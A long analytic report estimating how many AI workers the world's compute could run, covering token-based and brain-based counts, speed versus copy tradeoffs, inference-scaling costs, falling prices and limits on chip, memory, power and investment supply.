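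| 2024 comparison, highest method, 2030 | 6 billion AGIs | Tokens get no more expensive | 29 billion |
| Dean, end of 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed | New chips and a much smaller model | 93–240 million |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 7 million workers | GPT-5 needs about ten times as many tokens as a person | 80 million |
| Chan and colleagues, OpenAI | 20 million researchers | A day of research takes 500,000 tokens | 42 million |

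Measured in tokens per day, OpenAI's fleet in 2025 was already larger than the one Aschenbrenner projected for about 2027. His 100 million human-equivalents would together produce 14 trillion tokens a day, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion for GPT-5. His published number of human-equivalents is higher because he assumes a slow rate of human thought, so fewer tokens count as one human's thinking.

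The recalculated column measures only the supply of tokens. It would be a fair count of workers if an AI needed as many tokens as a person, but GPT-5 usually seems to need more. Epoch AI's adjustment for this reduces the count from 80 million to 7 million. That change is larger than the difference between most of the forecasts for 2025 to 2027.

### Growth from better software

The same chips can run more copies of a model when engineers reduce the compute each copy needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 10 from efficiency and 2.5 from additional inference hardware. The factor of 10 is based on falling prices. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about 4 cents per million.

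This probably overstates the growth. Part of the fall in price came from cheaper computing, which the 2.5 may already include. The theoretical argument for the factor of 10 is also shaky, because it assumes that doubling effective training compute (the arithmetic used in training, adjusted for better methods) roughly halves the computing needed to run a model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the Chinchilla rule to calculate, in a footnote, that halving it takes a fourfold increase. Since effective training compute grows about tenfold a year, efficiency would then improve by a factor of only 3.2 a year, and the population would grow eightfold.

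Even eightfold growth a year would turn 7 million workers into about 450 million in two years. This assumes owners use every improvement to run more copies of a model with the same abilities, but so far they have mostly moved on to better models.

Chan and colleagues expect that, once AI does all the research, the current pace of efficiency gains would increase the automated workforce a hundredfold "over months or years". They cite prices falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold increase would take between eight months and two years, compared with the seven decades it took the number of researchers in the United States to grow that much.

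### Counting brains instead of tokens

Some forecasters divide the hardware's FLOP/s by those of a human brain, instead of counting tokens. With 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain and OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day, the result is much smaller:

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 86,400 seconds) = about 116,000 brains

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million workers. This is an arithmetic error, since the ratio is 70. A 500-fold gap would fit an estimate of 50 million, so the figure of 500 may come from an earlier version of the calculation.

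Even a factor of 70 is too high, because the 116,000 brains in the brain method run day and night, while Epoch AI counts eight-hour workdays. Those brains would do the work of about 350,000 people, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

The rest of the gap comes from how much computation each method allows per worker. Divided among 7 million workers, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP comes to 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP each for a day's work. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s uses 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP in eight hours. If both figures are right, GPT-5 needs a twentieth as much computation as a brain for a day's work on the tasks it can do. This is possible, since a brain also has to see, move a body and keep learning, and some of its activity may not contribute to the task.

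The figure for the brain could also be wrong. Under Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same hardware would match anywhere from 12 million brains down to 1,200. The critic of the 2024 comparison thought 10^14 was a better guess, which would give 1.2 million. That range includes Epoch AI's 7 million, so the disagreement between the two central estimates is weaker evidence against either than it first appears.

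The methods also suit different kinds of AI. Token counts apply to existing models and the work they can already do. An AI that could replace a researcher completely might need much more computation for each hour of work, because the model is larger or thinks for longer. If it needed as much as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, OpenAI's 2025 fleet could supply hundreds of thousands of workers rather than millions.

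### More copies or faster ones

A fleet that can do the work of 10 million people at human speed could instead run at most 1 million copies at ten times that speed, because running 10 million copies that fast would take ten times as many tokens per second.

The table applies this to Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by 7 million workers gives about 2.7 million tokens per workday.

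| Tokens a second for each copy | Copies, at most | Pace of each copy | Human workdays done each day, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 million | A tenth of a person's | 7 million |
| 100 | 2.2 million | About the same as a person's | 7 million |
| 1,000 | 220,000 | About ten times a person's | 7 million |

The estimated 7 million workers correspond to 2.2 million copies of GPT-5 running at 100 tokens a second, a fairly normal speed for a commercial model. Each copy works at about the pace of a person but does three shifts a day.

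The fastest row is also optimistic, because it leaves out the output lost by speeding up each copy. By Steinhardt's rule, running copies k² times as fast cuts total output by a factor of k, so running them ten times as fast would cut it by a factor of about 3.2. The 220,000 copies in the last row would fall to 70,000, doing 2.2 million workdays a day instead of 7 million.

Steinhardt seems to have misapplied this rule in his forecast for 2030. He wrote that a developer could run either 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed or 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed. The second arrangement would produce five times as much work as the first, but under the rule it should produce a fifth as much. The developer could therefore run only 14,400 copies at the higher speed. Each could do a year's thinking in about three days, but there would be only enough copies to staff a large company.

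Dean forecasts that a thousand of the chips planned for 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or only 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Dean expects developers to choose a speed between these two, and to favour speed more from 2028, when additional copies would contribute less.

Running many copies at high speed, as some forecasts imagine, would therefore take far more hardware than either large numbers or high speed alone. If the 50 million inhabitants of Amodei's imaginary country worked day and night at ten times human pace, they would do 1.5 billion human workdays of work every day. At GPT-5's 2.7 million tokens per workday, that would require about 4,000 trillion tokens a day, over 200 times as many as OpenAI's fleet could generate in autumn 2025.

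## What a capable AI costs to run, and whether the first ones will be scarce

Inference scaling, which lets a model use more computation on each task, often improves the result but reduces the number of AI systems that the same hardware can run at once. If AI first matches human experts only by using an enormous amount of computation on each task, the first expert-level systems will be few and expensive.

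### Buying better answers with more computation

Inference scaling can involve having a model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or check and revise its own work. OpenAI made the approach prominent in 2024 with o1, a model trained to reason at length. On a hard mathematics test, o1 solved more problems when it used more computation on each one, but each further gain required multiplying the computation. OpenAI then showed a successor, o3, using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of running o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at about $3,000 per puzzle.

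Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, offers a rule of thumb for comparing inference scaling with the older way of improving models, which is to use more computation in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

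By this rule, using 100 times as much inference computation on each task helps as much as doing about 25 times (10^1.4) as much pre-training.

A developer can run far more copies of an AI if it reaches a given ability through more training rather than more inference. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 25 times the training compute has five times as many parameters, so each token takes five times as much computation. To train it in the same number of days, the developer needs 25 times as much hardware, which can then run five times as many copies as before. The inference route adds no hardware, and the existing chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks as before, so a developer who takes this route can do 1/500 as many tasks as one who trains the larger model.

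Ord expects extra inference to help most with tasks that reward methodical reasoning and whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. With many methods, more computation eventually stops helping. But users can adjust the amount to the task, using 1,000 times the normal amount for a difficult proof and no extra for an email, so any scarcity would affect the hardest work most.

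### Why the first experts might be few

Holden Karnofsky, an early writer on the subject, expected the first human-level AIs to be numerous. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* quotes his claim that whoever created the first one could use the same computing power to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". The paper then considers what would change if the first AGIs cost as much to run as o3 at its highest setting.

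Suppose a fleet can generate 5 trillion tokens a day. The table shows how many workers it supports as each one uses more tokens. Costs assume $10 per million tokens, the rate Epoch AI uses for GPT-5. The last column gives the time needed to write a workday's tokens in a single sequence at 100 tokens a second.

| Tokens per human workday | Workers supported | Cost of a workday | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
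| 500,000 | 10 million | $5 | 1.4 hours |
| 5 million | 1 million | $50 | 14 hours |
| 50 million | 100,000 | $500 | 5.8 days |
| 500 million | 10,000 | $5,000 | 58 days |

If a day's work takes 50 million tokens, an AI worker still costs less than a human expert, who might earn $950 a day. But there would be only 100,000 AI workers instead of 10 million, and each would take most of a week to do a day's work unless it could split its thinking among several parallel attempts. They would outnumber the staff of the leading AI companies by about ten to one, but there would be only one for every 10,000 knowledge workers worldwide.

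In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that if inference per task rises a hundredfold, a developer could deploy a new model on only 1 per cent as many tasks at launch, and that the first human-level systems might cost more than human labour. Earlier trends suggested that they would cost far less, so a developer could use the profits to rent more chips and run still more copies. High running costs would delay that cycle, and might give safety researchers time to study the systems, and governments time to see them demonstrated, before they transform society. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also predicts fewer copies and more expensive first systems if developers put more of their resources into inference.

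Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worked out an example shortly after OpenAI announced o3. He compared it with earlier estimates by Karnofsky, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, which implied tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents as soon as AI surpassed top experts. OpenAI was then spending about $5 billion a year on computing. If that tripled each year for three years, it would reach about $15 million an hour. Greenblatt supposed that a human expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI to match one costs ten times as much:

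$15 million ÷ ($300 × 10) = 5,000 running at any time

5,000 × 4 = 20,000 human-equivalents

The factor of four allows for nights and weekends. The tenfold cost is an illustrative assumption, and the result changes in proportion to it. At that price, the developer might not want to run many of these systems. It could instead use less computation per task and complete more tasks at a slightly lower standard, or hire people.

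### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

Greenblatt didn't expect the shortage to last. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cost about a hundredth as much as GPT-4 and was perhaps as capable overall. He estimated that the two were trained about a year and a half apart, which implies a twentyfold improvement each year. If automated research raised that rate to fiftyfold, his 20,000 workers would become a million within a year. In a later reply, he said the shortage might last three months or less.

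Price data also show that AI is getting cheaper to run, but at widely varying rates. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of six tests, and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 cost 12 cents per million and did better on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI cautions that they may not persist.

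A cheaper token doesn't guarantee a cheaper task, because:

cost of a task = tokens used × price per token

If the price per token falls to a third but a new model uses 30 times as many tokens, the task costs ten times as much. A model with a higher price per token can also cost less per task if it needs far fewer tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this by calculating what it cost to run whole tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. They attribute about threefold of this to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Prices fell fastest for the strongest models, dropping 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. This supports the view that a shortage of expert-level AI would end quickly,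 though each band contains few models.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest and strongest models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Reaching a given score gets cheaper over time, but developers spend more to reach higher ones. On GPQA, scores would have improved about half as fast if the cost of running the test had been held constant. Holding the cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and programming.

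List prices show the same split. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price per token halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. Flagship prices followed no clear trend, which Du attributes to models that reason at length and cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Louis Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate of how fast prices are falling. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a measure of each model's ability based on many tests. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of the same models fell only 7 per cent a year. Adjusted for the greater ability of new models, the price fell about 40 per cent a year, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 per cent. All of that adjusted fall came in 2025.

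The gap between Zhu and the other studies comes only partly from what they measure. Zhu's main index covers the whole market, whereas Epoch AI looks only for the cheapest model that reaches a certain score. But when Zhu followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, its price per token fell by 37 per cent a year for a moderate level and 57 per cent for a higher one. Both declines are far slower than Epoch AI's minimum of ninefold a year, though the two studies cover different periods.

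Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and concluded that the data "do not establish" a decline, but the data don't rule one out either. The number of tokens each model needs comes from a single round of measurements in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. The calculation also covers only 14 of the 87 models that Luke Emberson and David Roodman used to estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI published the same rate in a September 2026 article that describes AI as getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology.

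The table shows how long an ability would take to become 10 and 100 times cheaper at each rate. A tenfold fall would bring the cost of Greenblatt's first AI experts down to that of human experts. A hundredfold fall would raise the number of AI workers in the earlier example from 100,000 back to 10 million, if the fall came entirely from using less computation.

| Measure | Fall in a year | Time to fall 10-fold | Time to fall 100-fold |
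|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, price per token adjusted for ability | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years | 9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of a test score | 5- to 10-fold | 12–17 months | 2–2.9 years |
| Emberson and Roodman, cost of completing tasks | 13-fold | 11 months | 1.8 years |
| Epoch AI, cheapest token price for a test score | 9- to 900-fold | 4–13 months | 8–25 months |

The middle two rows are the most relevant to scarcity because they track the cost of a fixed achievement, including the number of tokens it takes. They suggest that if the first expert-level AI systems cost ten times as much as people, they would remain more expensive for about a year. The estimates could be too optimistic, since developers can train small models to do well on a familiar test without matching everything the older, larger models could do. They could also be too pessimistic if AI systems speed up the research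 that makes models cheaper, as Greenblatt expects.

### AI costs and human wages

Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. The GPT-5 estimate assumes 100,000 to 1 million tokens at $10 per million. Even at $10, GPT-5 costs a fifth as much as a $50 engineer, but this comparison assumes that it succeeds. If a $10 attempt fails half the time and a $100 engineer then does the work, the average cost is $60. In GDPval, having experts check the work removed nearly all of GPT-5's cost advantage.

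Long tasks can cost far more. In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a chart from METR to calculate what agents cost for each hour that the same work takes a person. Every model had a length of task at which it gave the best value. At that point, the cost ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The cost rose steeply as the tasks approached the limit of what each model could do:

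| Agent and task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Grok 4, best value | $0.40 |
| Grok 4, near its limit | $13 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3, 90-minute tasks | $350 |
| Human software engineer | $120 |

By these figures, GPT-5 spent about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, or about 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. The agent still failed about half the time at its limit. Ord infers that part of the growth in METR's time horizons comes from developers spending more on each task. He compares the results to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

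The exact figures are uncertain. METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and Ord suspects its estimates are several times too high. The chart also covers few models, and METR runs its agents for longer than necessary so that it can be sure of finding their best performance. Ord calls the evidence that hourly costs are rising "moderate".

In another essay, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues that most recent gains in reasoning come from using more computation each time a model runs. In its reply, Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that training by trial and reward doesn't seem to let a model do more in each forward pass. However, it thinks this kind of training has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. A task that takes more steps because it is longer also takes a person longer, so the AI's cost relative to a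 wage need not rise.

### The price of matching experts at research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides newer data on long runs and a more direct check on whether the first expert-level systems are expensive. In this test, AI models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight AI research problems. A separate AI agent wrote the code and ran each experiment on a single H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time over as many as five days. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much chip time each model needed to reach a given score with how much the best human expert on that problem needed.

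Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the first model to clearly beat the experts in this test, needed less than half as much, an advantage of 2.3 times (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, including the chip and the agent that wrote the code. The human attempts cost about 30 times as much, at $9,123 each on the same basis, with salaries at $119 an hour.

This is strong evidence that expert-level ability doesn't always arrive at a high price, but the research was of an unusually convenient kind, with small problems and a reliable score that the models could see after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, the older Opus 5.0 fell from slightly better than the experts to about half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The test also gave every participant a problem, so it didn't measure the ability to choose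 a good one.

Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the effect of extra thinking. They made Opus 5.0 keep working while an experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It used the time to read more widely, predict results and decide in advance when to abandon an experiment. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with chip time and raised the total cost by 53 per cent. The margin of error on the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

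Taken at face value, the gain equals 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate. Opus 5.5 did about as well without the extra thinking, and the modified Opus 5.0 cost 42 per cent more to run. Users who paid for more inference on the older model got close to the ability of the next one, which soon offered it for less. The extra thinking could still be worthwhile when experiments are expensive. A 1.38-fold gain in efficiency saves 28 per cent of the chip time, which is worth little on one H100 but a lot in a project that uses thousands.

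Running costs can also fall without a new model. In preliminary tests, letting the software reuse more of its cached text cut the cost of the model designing the experiments to about a fifth, with no effect on the model's performance. This took only a small change, so the cost of an ability when it first appears may include a lot of waste.

### Plentiful experts and scarce superhumans

Greenblatt points out that the end of a shortage of expert-level AI workers could be the start of a shortage of better ones. Suppose better methods reduce the tokens that an expert-level worker needs from 50 million a workday to 500,000. The hardware that ran 100,000 experts can now run 10 million. Its owner could instead run 100,000 workers and let each keep using 50 million tokens a workday, 100 times as many as an expert needs. If the extra computation still improves their work, they will be substantially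 better than any human expert.

Abundant expert labour might therefore arrive together with a small number of superhuman systems. Greenblatt thinks this could add to the dangers. On the older view that ability comes mainly from training, a developer with millions of expert-level AI workers would have to train a new model to get more capable ones. With inference scaling, it could get them by changing how it uses its existing chips.

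This depends on how far performance keeps rising with computation. *TasteVal* tested an increase of about half in total cost, which gives little evidence about the effect of a hundredfold increase. If ability levels off soon after expert level, the owner gains more from running 10 million experts.

### Price and cost when copies are scarce

Most of the figures above are prices, which can differ greatly from what it costs to run a model. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in autumn 2025, 480,000 H100-equivalents and 19 trillion tokens a day, allow a rough comparison. At a rent of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent:

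480,000 × $2 × 24 = $23 million a day

$23 million ÷ 19 trillion tokens = $1.20 per million tokens

This is about an eighth of the $10 that Epoch AI uses as GPT-5's price. The rest has to cover staff, training and free users, as well as any profit. Companies may also sell below cost to win customers. Zhu warns that subsidies and strategic pricing may put list prices far from cost. Gundlach and colleagues look separately at models that anyone can download and run, because competition leaves little room for a mark-up on them. The prices of these models fell somewhat more slowly than prices overall, which suggests that part of the general fall came from shrinking profits, not cheaper computation.

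A shortage would raise the price further above the running cost. At $1.20 per million tokens, an AI worker that needs 50 million tokens a day costs $60 a day to run. If only 100,000 of them exist and millions of employers want one, customers will bid against each other. Someone who would otherwise pay an expert $950 a day might pay almost that much for the AI, nearly 16 times its running cost. The price could go even higher for work that no available person can do. A developer might also earn more by using the systems for its own research than by selling access to them, in which case outsiders would not be able to buy access.

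Competition between developers wouldn't necessarily bring the price down to $60. If they were all short of chips, they would bid up the rent, and the chips' owners would collect much of the difference. Greenblatt's calculation leaves out this effect. A higher rent makes each AI worker more expensive, but it doesn't change how many workers a given number of chips can run. An AI that sells for as much as a human expert could therefore need a great deal of hardware, or it could need little hardware but be in short supply.

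## How many AI chips exist and how fast supply can grow

How long AI workers stay scarce depends partly on how many chips exist to run them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold AI hardware equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. No company or government publishes such a total, so Epoch AI derives it from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports.

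### Counting the chips

Nvidia's chips make up over 60 per cent of the total and are the easiest to count. The company reports its revenue every quarter, though it doesn't consistently give sales of each model. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, its revenue from computing hardware was $102.3 billion. To estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, Epoch AI uses the company's statements to investors to split revenue between models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists about 681,000 H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory) at $25,000 each, or $17 billion in total.

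The next step is to convert each chip model into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak 8-bit operations per second with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its individual estimates a 90 per cent interval whose upper end is about twice its lower end. The figures for Amazon's chips are the least certain. The count covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and it doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Retired chips make little difference while supply grows this fast, because most of the world's AI hardware is less than two years old.

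Some of the 20 million were still in boxes or half-built data centres. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware after delivery. If that delay is typical, 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. A six-month delay would lower the figure to 12 million.

The stock roughly tripled during 2025. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown but can't rule out that they reflect chance or a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, reach customers.

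### Owners, users and uses

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had about a quarter. Customs records suggest that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

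OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware the five largest American AI developers had available in December 2025. Only OpenAI, among the five, has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres over time. Its capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

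| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the 16 million that were probably running. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and choose advertisements. Smaller developers and cloud customers use another part of it for work ranging from image generation to biology.

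In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers and the other half for research and development. The research share was larger in 2024, and most of it went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produced its models. Even the largest training runs use only about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed computing capacity while they last, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*.

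The share of chips serving customers may fall further. Dean expects a leading company at the end of 2027 to use about 20 per cent of its chips for customers, 20 per cent for training runs, 20 per cent for generating artificial training data, and most of the rest for experiments. Such a company could have a huge number of chips and still offer outsiders few AI workers.

The top developers' share of the world's computing power has been growing. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. Suppose two companies together hold 20 per cent of the world's total and quadruple their computing power every year while the total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent within five. After that they could grow no faster than the chip industry.

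### A 2025 forecast against the record

In his April 2025 forecast of chip supply for *AI 2027*, Dean estimated the world's stock of AI chips at 10 million H100-equivalents. He expected it to reach 18 million by the end of 2025, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027.

The first figure was about right. It lies between the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running and the 20 million that had been sold. To test the others, take the 13 million or so sold in 2025 and let annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold:

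13.3 million × 2.5 = 33 million sold in 2026

20 million + 33 million = 53 million by the end of 2026

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Sold | Running, with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 53 million (projected) | 42 million (projected) |
| 2027 | 100 million | 137 million (projected) | 108 million (projected) |

The forecast therefore looks accurate for chips in operation and somewhat low for chips sold. It could still prove wrong in 2027, but only if growth slowed sharply. Even if sales rose by only 40 per cent that year, the total sold would reach 100 million.

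Dean underestimated spending on AI data centres, expecting $600 billion worldwide in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expects the annual rate to approach $1 trillion during 2026. The two totals may not cover exactly the same things, but buyers appear to have paid more than he expected for about the amount of hardware he expected.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

Dean's forecast assumes that computing power grows about 2.25-fold a year, with a factor of 1.35 from better chips and 1.65 from making more of them. Making more chips requires three things at once, and a shortage of any one holds back the other two.

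The first is silicon wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced ones. Dean estimates that AI chips took up at most 3 per cent of TSMC's two most advanced types of production line in 2023, so AI companies have been able to grow by taking capacity that would otherwise make chips for phones and computers. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need only about 40 per cent of those lines by 2027. But AI companies can't keep growing this way for long, and Dean expects a shortage of wafers to cut the growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027.

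Advanced packaging joins a finished processor to its memory with thousands of very fine connections. TSMC dominates this step too. It reportedly expanded its packaging capacity 2.5-fold between 2023 and 2024, then announced plans for 1.6-fold growth a year through 2026. Dean guessed that TSMC would exceed this plan and double capacity each year, but that newer chips would be harder to package, so he settled on growth of about 1.65-fold a year.

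Output can still jump when a large customer wants more. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the quarter before. Epoch AI counts the shipment as 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the previous quarter's, because the newer TPUs are more powerful. Dean estimates that the whole world produced the same amount in 2023. The packaging shortage may not be over, though, since Google may have taken capacity that other buyers wanted.

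Memory is now the tightest of the three. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix makes about 60 per cent of it, and Samsung and Micron make most of the rest. Taller stacks hold more data but are harder to build, and the industry is moving from 8 layers to 12 and 16. By May 2026 memory made up nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030.

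Supply can still grow during a shortage of this kind, which means only that buyers want more than manufacturers can make at current prices. The memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year, faster than their arithmetic at 3.4-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). This affects the number of AI workers because each copy needs so much memory for its cache on long jobs. Epoch AI also rated chips by how well they run agents, counting memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By that measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold by arithmetic alone. H100-equivalents therefore understate how quickly the hardware for AI workers has been improving.

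### Electricity

In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the chips Epoch AI had counted needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. Epoch AI's power figures usually cover only the chips. If this one does too, cooling and other equipment would roughly double it, to about 20 gigawatts.

Dean expects 62 gigawatts at the end of 2027, about 50 of them in the United States. The American share would be under 4 per cent of the country's generating capacity, so the country has enough power stations, but getting the electricity to one site is difficult. A data centre that draws as much power as a city needs new transmission lines and transformers, and its owner may wait years for the grid operator to connect it. Some developers avoid the queue by installing gas turbines on the site. They can also split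 the work between sites, and Epoch AI expects large AI jobs to run this way for the same reason.

So far this hasn't stopped individual sites from growing. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Better chips help because they do more work with the same electricity. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while its electrical capacity tripled.

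### Money

The largest cloud companies have paid for most of the growth. By the spring, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had announced plans for $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77 per cent more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon then raised its plan to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in July in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*.

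These companies can't keep funding such increases from their earnings. Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of the same four and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings, and growth depends on whether lenders and investors still expect good returns.

Demand gives companies some reason to expand supply, because high rental prices for chips make new data centres more profitable. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens people use was growing roughly tenfold a year, about three times as fast as the hardware's ability to produce them. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, although maturing technologies normally get cheaper.

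AI investment is already about $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 per cent of world output. Once the top developers have absorbed most of the world's supply of computing power, total investment would have to more than double every year for their computing power to keep quadrupling. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. If investment stayed level, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, but by a smaller percentage each year.

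### From chips to workers

In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, 480,000 H100-equivalents support 7 million digital workers, or about 15 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents used only for inference would support about 290 million.

Another estimate, from the newsletter writer Milkweed's *Compute as People*, is that an H100 can do the work of two experts. In METR's tests, about $80 of AI use replaced 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour, which is half the hourly cost of an H100 from Amazon's cloud service. The calculation overstates the hardware needed by treating the price of AI as all hardware cost, but it also uses a very high rental price for the chip, and the two errors nearly cancel. If an eighth of the price pays for hardware, as in the estimate for GPT-5, and an H100 rents for $2 an hour, an hour of expert work takes about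 0.38 H100-hours instead of 0.5.

Dividing by the brain's estimated computation gives far fewer workers, about one for every four H100-equivalents. Like Milkweed's experts, these workers work around the clock, so the table also gives the equivalent number of people working eight hours a day.

| Method | Workers per H100-equivalent | Workers on 20 million | As eight-hour workers |
|---|---|---|---|
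| Tokens per workday, from Epoch AI | 15 | 290 million | 290 million |
| Half an H100-hour per expert hour, from Milkweed | 2 | 40 million | 120 million |
| Brain's computation | 0.24 | 5 million | 15 million |

All three could be far off. Scaled up to the world's chips, Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval runs from 17 million to 12.5 billion AI workers. At the top of that range, AI workers would already outnumber people.

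Much depends on how long the jobs are. *Is a compute crunch coming?* modelled all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in large racks, about 40 per cent of the world's supply, running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI adjusted the simulation to match 111 real test runs of Kimi K2.6's predecessor. The table scales the results up to all the world's AI chips and assumes that a workday takes 2.7 million tokens, the figure for GPT-5.

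| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output of the Blackwell chips (tokens a second) | Workers on all the world's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 480 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 40 million |

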